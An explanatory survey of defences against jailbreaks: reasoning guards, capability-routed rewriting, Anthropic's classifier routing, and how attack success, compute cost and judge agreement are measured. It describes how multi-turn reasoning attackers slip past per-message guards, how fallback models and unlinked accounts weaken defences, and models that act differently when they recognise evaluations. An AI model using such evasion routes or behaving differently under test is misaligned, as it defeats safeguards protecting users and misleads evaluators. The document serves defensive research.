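One reasoning guard, ARBITER, writes the strongest innocent interpretation of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and decides which the prompt supports better. For the teacher who wants a sample scam email, it would compare the case that the email is for a lesson about fraud with the case that it is for a real fraud. This takes 9.8 seconds per prompt on a powerful graphics card, which delays the user's answer if the main model has to wait for the verdict.

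*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) introduced a faster version called LR-GUARD. It gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 32 new tokens to replace the written analysis: eight for the innocent interpretation, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. The software adds these tokens to the end of the prompt, and the model processes them all at once instead of writing an analysis token by token.

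ARBITER serves as the teacher. For each stage of the analysis, training brings the new model's activations closer to the teacher's by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i \in \{s, u, d\}} \big[1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\big]$$

where $s$, $u$ and $d$ stand for the safe interpretation, the unsafe interpretation and the deliberation between them. The vector $h_i$ summarises the teacher's activations over its written text, and $z_i$ summarises the new model's activations at the matching tokens. Each term is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The model also learns from correct verdicts, and a separate component learns to turn its activations back into readable text.

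LR-GUARD takes about 0.5 seconds per prompt. The table compares it with two other guards trained on the same prompt collection, WildGuardMix. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

| Guard | Reasoning | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | None | 88.9% | 81.9% |
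| ARBITER | Written | 89.1% | 81.9% |
| LR-GUARD | In activations | 88.9% | 82.3% |

LR-GUARD was faster and lost almost no accuracy. But WildGuard, which does not reason, did about as well as either of the others, so these results are weak evidence that a guard needs to reason.

On WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, LR-GUARD caught 96.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Its lowest false-positive rate was 1.38%, on prompts from real chatbot users, where it caught 85% of the unsafe ones. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, a guard with those lower rates would catch 85 and wrongly flag about 1,380 harmless ones.

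A company may also want to tell users why it blocked them. LR-GUARD can reconstruct its analysis as text, which brings the total time to about 2.8 seconds. One annotator checked 100 reconstructions and found that the conclusion matched the guard's verdict in only 85. A blocked user could therefore receive an explanation that supports the opposite decision.

### Judging a whole conversation

Islam and colleagues tested LR-GUARD on single prompts from fixed collections, and did not include an attacker that adapted to it. A reasoning attacker can open with a greeting and approach its goal gradually. If it later asks for more detail on the second step, the guard cannot determine whether the request is dangerous without context that shows what the step is.

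Checking each message separately also makes a false alarm more likely as a conversation gets longer. If the false-positive rate were 1.38% per message and errors were independent, a harmless ten-message conversation would have a $1 - 0.9862^{10} \approx 13\%$ chance of triggering the guard at least once.

A guard that reads the whole conversation can detect escalation, but it has more to process. Rereading everything at each of ten turns means processing 55 messages instead of ten, although reusing earlier computations can save some of that work. The guard also reads the flattery and claims about research that the attacker wrote to persuade the target, and these might mislead the guard too. Training it would require conversations labelled as a whole, including harmless ones that touch on alarming subjects.

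Checking the target's answers avoids part of this problem, because a successful attack has to produce harmful material somewhere, even if the attacker disguises its purpose. A good output guard could catch many answers that contain detailed, usable harmful guidance without analysing the conversation that led to them. It would be less reliable if the harmful information were spread over several answers.

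### Capability-Routed Guard

Liu and colleagues published their own defence, Capability-Routed Guard, in August 2026. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, reads the prompt before the target does. It identifies the task the user wants done and separates it from any role-play, claimed authority or ready-made reasoning around it. It then gives the request a risk score $r$ from 0 to 5, which determines the basic route:

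$$\text{route}(r) = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } r \geq T_b \\ \text{soft} & \text{if } T_s \leq r < T_b \\ \text{pass} & \text{if } r < T_s \end{cases}$$

The thresholds $T_b$ and $T_s$ set how cautious the system is. The smaller model can also change the route, for example by moving a high-scoring request to the soft route if the answer is harmless common knowledge.

A blocked request gets a standard refusal and never reaches the target. On the other two routes, the target receives a cleaned-up version of the request if the original contained a disguise. The soft route also limits the target's reasoning, to 1,024 tokens for Gemini or low reasoning effort for OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues want this limit to stop attackers' disguises from exploiting long reasoning. But OpenAI found that longer thinking made o1-preview harder to jailbreak when a request clearly broke the rules,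 so the limit could sometimes make the target easier to jailbreak.

After the target answers, a check called TraceCheck compares the answer and any visible reasoning with the task the smaller model identified. If the target refuses a request that the smaller model considers harmless, a fallback model answers it briefly.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on five published attacks that disguise a harmful request, for instance as fiction, a cipher or a step in a longer piece of reasoning. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target. IntentionReasoner is a guard that reasons about the user's purpose and rewrites risky requests.

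| Defence | CoT-Hijacking | Mousetrap | SEAL | AutoRAN | FicDetail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% | 57% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 67% | 100% | 34% | 12% |
| Goal Priority | 85% | 1% | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| IntentionReasoner | 55% | 57% | 94% | 12% | 3% |
| Capability-Routed Guard | 12% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

With Capability-Routed Guard, no attack succeeded more than 15% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini. TraceCheck provided much of this protection, and without it CoT-Hijacking's success rate on Gemini rose from 12% to 26%.

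Liu and colleagues adapted one of the five attacks, CoT-Hijacking, to the defence, using full knowledge of the smaller model's instructions. More of the adapted attack's requests got past the first stage, but TraceCheck caught enough of the resulting answers to keep the success rate unchanged. This is a harder test than the safety reminder faced against DeepSeek-R1. However, the designers of a defence may not find its worst weaknesses, and they did not adapt the other four attacks.

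The system caused few extra refusals on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the share of harmless XSTest questions that went unanswered rose from 11.4% to 12.0%. On o4-mini, the share nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 8.8%, though Liu and colleagues consider both rates close to those of the unprotected models. Using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the prompts lowered the rate on Gemini to 3.2%, compared with 11.4% for the unprotected model, presumably because the fallback answered harmless questions that the target refused.

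The delay for ordinary users is less clear. Liu and colleagues timed only harmful requests that the defence stopped, many of which never reached the target. A harmless request has to wait for the smaller model before the target runs, and then for the final check.

They also did not test the system against a reasoning model that plans a long persuasive conversation. Rewriting requests might work well against such an attacker, because it could remove flattery and false credentials before they reach the target. But if the smaller model processes each message separately, every task it identifies may look harmless.

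### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable

Anthropic protects its most capable public model with several defences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic introduced this arrangement for general users in June 2026 with Fable 5. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected either, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

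Rerouting a wrongly flagged request annoys the user less than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. But it also lets an attacker carry on with the weaker fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The fallback therefore needs good safety training of its own, and the damage from a successful attack depends on what that model can do.

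Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only tasks inside the margin, and would need a much better jailbreak to get seriously dangerous help.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the researchers' technique had produced only routine defensive work. It then trained a new classifier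 that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

paddo reports that these safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, by 5.1 percentage points, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Anthropic still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone cause harm.

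Anthropic's most relevant evidence on long attacks comes from a test that gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task. The attacker could restart or return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, but at launch the company had not seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. An outside bug bounty also found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks) in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

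All of this concerns cybersecurity. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers also asked about subjects such as drugs and self-harm, which the new classifiers were not built to cover. On those subjects, protection depends more on the model's own training and the system prompt. The System Card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A persuasive attacker can easily invent such claims.

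Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that took skilled prompting and many retries would score low on the third criterion. Reasoning attackers can do both with little human effort, so the scale could underrate such jailbreaks.

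### Stopping models from acting as attackers

The company that hosts the attacking model may be able to detect a jailbreak attempt more easily than the target's safeguards, because the attacker is trying to hide its purpose from the target. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's system prompt contained both the harmful request and the instructions to jailbreak another model. Even a guard that reads one message at a time might have caught them.

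Hagendorff and colleagues want models trained to refuse to attack other models, but a company testing its own chatbot may give a model the same instructions as a criminal, and a criminal can claim to be running an authorised test. Anthropic's separate access arrangements for Mythos suggest a possible solution. The public version of a model could refuse such requests, while vetted testers used a version that would agree to them.

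Companies can also look for attacks across many conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. This gives its business customers less privacy, although Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data and does not train new models on it.

Monitoring of this kind could limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose an attack works in 2% of conversations and the company suspends an account after ten suspicious conversations. The attacker has a $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ chance of succeeding at least once before the suspension. With five accounts that the company doesn't link, the chance rises to $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$. Suspending accounts therefore works much better if new ones are hard to get.

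Downloadable models weaken both approaches, because people can remove the models' refusals and run them on hardware where no company sees the instructions. If attacking skill rises with general ability, as Panfilov and colleagues found, teaching closed models to refuse may delay the spread of stronger attackers only until open models catch up.

An attacker running on private hardware still has to send its messages to the target. If a company hosts the target, the company can add reminders, check the answers and suspend accounts. If the target is an open model too, its user can leave out all these protections and undo the model's safety training.

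## 2026: measuring resistance to reasoning attackers

A company that hosts a model can test its safeguards by having an automated attacker try to get past them. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) depends on both how the company ran the test and how well the model resists.

### What a test report has to state

An ASR of 2% means little if the attacker was much weaker than those the model will face in use. A report should identify the attacking model, give its score on a general benchmark so that readers can estimate the capability gap, and state how often the attacking model refused to attack. It should also give the number of turns per conversation and attempts per request. Jain and colleagues' attackers, for example, succeeded far more often with 15 rounds than with one.

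Readers also need to know what the attacker could see. An attacker that gets a judge's score after every reply, or can read the target's thinking trace, quickly learns which approach is working, but someone using a commercial chatbot often sees only the final answer.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also differ between versions of the same model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of its training. With ten attempts per request, ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 90% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. A company that tested the earlier version and released the later one would have underestimated the risk.

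Testers and developers can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, though Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are likely in cybersecurity. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company has better ways to ensure that only legitimate users have access. An answer that breaks the rules for Fable 5 could therefore be acceptable from another model.

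Finally, the report needs an over-refusal rate (ORR) from the same model with the same settings.

### From single attempts to pooled rates

Pooling many pairings of attacker and target can turn a low success rate into a high one, as in the Hagendorff study. If 36 independent pairings each succeeded on 5% of requests, at least one would succeed on about 84% of requests ($1 - 0.95^{36}$). Real pairings are not independent, because some requests are easier for every attacker, many pairings share a target, and attackers with the same instructions tend to try the same things. With the same 5% average, the pooled rate could be as low as 5%, if all 36 pairings succeeded on the same requests, or as high as 100%, if 20 of them each succeeded on a different 5%.

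The pairings that Hagendorff and colleagues tested overlapped a great deal. At least one target gave a top-scoring answer to 68 of the requests, and DeepSeek-V3 gave one to 63 of those.

An average rate is best for predicting how many harmful answers a model will give. If 0.5% of attack conversations succeed and a company expects 10,000 of them, it should expect about 50 successes. A worst-case rate is better when attackers can easily try again and a single success does the damage, for example by revealing a password.

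A company should also pool results across attackers, because it cannot choose who attacks its model. It has little reason to pool them across target models, since its users talk to only one. A regulator might pool results across targets to find out whether any widely available model will answer a particular request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a worst-case rate for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the $n$ attempts allowed. This gets much harder as $n$ grows. OpenAI reports the rate for several values of $n$, which is more informative than reporting it for one.

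### The computing cost of an attack

Counting attempts ignores differences in the resources each one takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. In a test that allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

The researchers propose measuring the attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs. An attack's total includes the FLOPs used to run the target, the judge and any attacking model, plus the extra calculations that some attacks need.

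For each budget of $\lambda$ attempts, $R(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation used per request, counting only up to the first success. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \geq 0.5\}$$

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with three attacks, allowing up to ten attempts at each request. The attacks were jailbreak templates, PAIR, and a search for effective strings of tokens that uses the target's gradients and therefore requires access to its weights. The table shows some of the results on HarmBench, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs). SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training.

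| Attack | Target | ASR after ten attempts | TFLOPs to reach 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8.2 |
| Templates | Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 |
| Templates | Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 |
| Templates | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-4B | 98% | 31.3 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 75% | 44.8 |
| Gradient search | Qwen3-4B | 36% | Not reached |
| Gradient search | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189.0 |

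The two Qwen2.5 models had similar success rates under the template attack, but reaching 50% risk took nearly three times as much computation for the larger one. The total includes the target's own computation, and a larger model uses more for every token, so the larger model did not necessarily resist for three times as many attempts. Someone who attacks a commercial model pays its price per token, which may not be proportional to the computation used.

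Comparing the two Qwen3 models avoids this problem because they are the same size. The safety training increased the computation needed to reach 50% risk by 16% for templates and 43% for PAIR, but made gradient search much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the model had trained on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that gradient search produces. Protection also varied by subject. For SafeRL under the template attack, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

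The absolute figures are doubtful. At the lengths the paper gives, a single call to its 8-billion-parameter judge should take at least 29 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals in the table. The study also covers only small open models and attacks that do not adapt to a particular defence.

None of the three attacks used a reasoning model, whose thinking would add greatly to the cost. An attacker with 32 billion parameters that wrote 5,000 tokens per turn for ten turns would use

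$$2 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times 50{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOPs}$$

or 3,200 TFLOPs, about 70 times what PAIR needed to reach 50% risk against SafeRL. But FLOPs leave out human labour, which is the cost that Hagendorff and colleagues expect reasoning attackers to reduce. A useful report would therefore give the price of an attack and the hours of skilled work as well as the computation.

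### Agreement between judges

The three judge models in the Hagendorff study scored answers for harm from 0 to 5. Agreement between the judges was 0.848 to 0.917 by intraclass correlation (ICC), depending on the attacker, but only 0.469 to 0.549 by Cohen's kappa.

The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to disagreement between judges. In its simplest form,

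$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from that source. Cohen's kappa compares two judges at a time and corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers to which both judges give the same score, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. In its basic form, kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as scores of 0 and 5, while the ICC accounts for how close the scores are.

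An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The judges never differ by more than one point, and the ICC is 0.96. They give the same score to six of the ten answers, compared with 2.1 expected by chance, so kappa is $(0.6 - 0.21)/(1 - 0.21) \approx 0.49$. If only a 5 counts as a success, the success rate is 20% according to judge A and 40% according to judge B. A high ICC supports comparisons of average harm scores, but kappa is better for detecting disagreement that could affect a success rate based on the top score.

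Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores. An average can reach 5 only if all three judges give a 5, so if the researchers used the average to count successes, one lenient judge could not have produced a success alone. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* required at least four of five judges to agree. If the judges' mistakes were independent and each judge wrongly flagged 16% of harmless answers, as GPT-4 did in Chao and colleagues' comparison, the panel would wrongly flag only about 0.3%. If each judge caught 90% of real jailbreaks, the panel would catch 92%.

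Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller than this. The panel also reviewed only apparent successes, so it could not find any jailbreaks the earlier check had missed. In the Hagendorff study, Grok 3 wrote the harmful requests and was both a target and a judge. Models can agree because they share a bias, so people should check a sample of the answers, including some that the judges scored as harmless.

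### Severity and accuracy

Most attack success rates weight every request equally. Suppose two models each fail on five of 50 requests. One helps with five insulting messages and the other with five plans for serious violence, yet both have an attack success rate of 10%.

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote their own benchmark partly because they found many redundant or nonsensical requests in existing ones, such as requests for videos. A model that cannot make videos will fail to fulfil a request for one however unsafe it is, and near-duplicate requests lead to the same weakness being counted several times. The new benchmark contained clearer violations, but its subjects ranged from counterfeiting to explosives, and a detailed answer on either can get the top harm score. Researchers should report results by severity as well as by subject, using severity levels that experts set before the test.

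A high score does not establish that an answer is correct, because a judge model may reward quantities, technical terms and numbered steps even if the target model invented them. A short, accurate answer that supplies one missing step could be more dangerous than a long, wrong one with a higher score. Testers can check computer code by running it on an isolated system, but answers in chemistry or biology may need review by qualified experts under controlled conditions. Testers could also ask the jailbroken model harmless technical questions with known answers to see whether the jailbreak makes it less accurate, though this would be only indirect evidence.

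### Jailbreak results in recent system cards

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Automated attackers had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models look worse than they would on a neutral set, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data, to check whether the model's resistance carried over to new attacks.

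In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attackers wrote these prompts against earlier models too, the difference overstates the improvement.

The multi-turn test is closer to the Hagendorff study, because the attackers change their strategy in response to the model's answers. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. OpenAI does not name these attackers in its description of the test, so outsiders cannot estimate the capability gap. 鲍 writes in the Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested.

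The Astra card also shows how much the choice of rate matters for prompt injection. On OpenAI's own test, which averages over single queries, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results do not conflict, because the attacks differ, but each alone would give a very different impression of Astra's resistance.

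The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had got worse in both of its new models, so in November it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Both the ASR and the ORR need measuring again after such a change. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Models that recognise evaluations might refuse more readily in them than in ordinary use.

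SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's separate classifiers turned off, the model rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that always refused them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. But testing only the model, as OpenAI does in its main jailbreak evaluations, does not measure what a user of the finished product could obtain.

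Account history can also affect the result. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An automated tester that sends thousands of harmful requests from one account may get flagged, and would then be testing a more cautious model than a new attacker would face.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

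Finding no jailbreak gives only limited assurance. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A more skilled attacker might do better, as AISI's short test of Fable 5 suggested. AISI's alignment and monitorability tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI includes in its system card, do not measure jailbreak resistance.

### A specimen test report

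A company that plans to use Heron, an invented model, might ask its supplier for the following details of how it was tested. The testers used the released version of Heron at its default thinking setting, from accounts with no record of misuse. The attacker was an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, a score of 80% on MMLU-Pro and no safety training. It refused to attack in fewer than 1% of conversations, and the testers repeated those conversations.

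The attacker made 20 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. Each attempt was a conversation of up to ten turns. The attacker kept notes between attempts and could see Heron's answers but not Heron's traces or the judges' scores. An attempt succeeded if at least two of three judges found usable help with the original request. The testers also sent 1,000 harmless requests, many of which looked alarming. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

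| Measure | Model alone | With all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 4.0% (160 of 4,000) | 0.6% (24 of 4,000) |
| Requests with a success in 20 attempts | 31% (62 of 200; 25–38%) | 7% (14 of 200; 4–11%) |
| The same, for the most severe requests | 15% (6 of 40; 7–29%) | 2.5% (1 of 40; 0–13%) |
| Successful answers that experts found accurate | 70 of 160 | 9 of 24 |
| Attacker computation to reach 25% risk | 33,000 TFLOPs | Not reached |
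| Harmless requests refused (ORR) | 3.0% (30 of 1,000; 2–4%) | 5.2% (52 of 1,000; 4–7%) |

With all its safeguards, Heron fails in 0.6% of conversations, but a persistent attacker gets harmful help with 7% of the requests. If the 20 attempts at each request were independent and the requests equally hard, the attacker would succeed on $1 - 0.994^{20} \approx 11\%$ of them. The actual rate is lower because several of the successes were on the same requests.

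The safeguards stop attacks on 48 more of the 200 harmful requests and cause 22 more refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. For a general chatbot, that is probably a good trade-off. An expert should read the answer from the one successful attack among the 40 most severe requests. The testers should also try many more requests of that severity, because with only 40, the true success rate could be as high as 13%.
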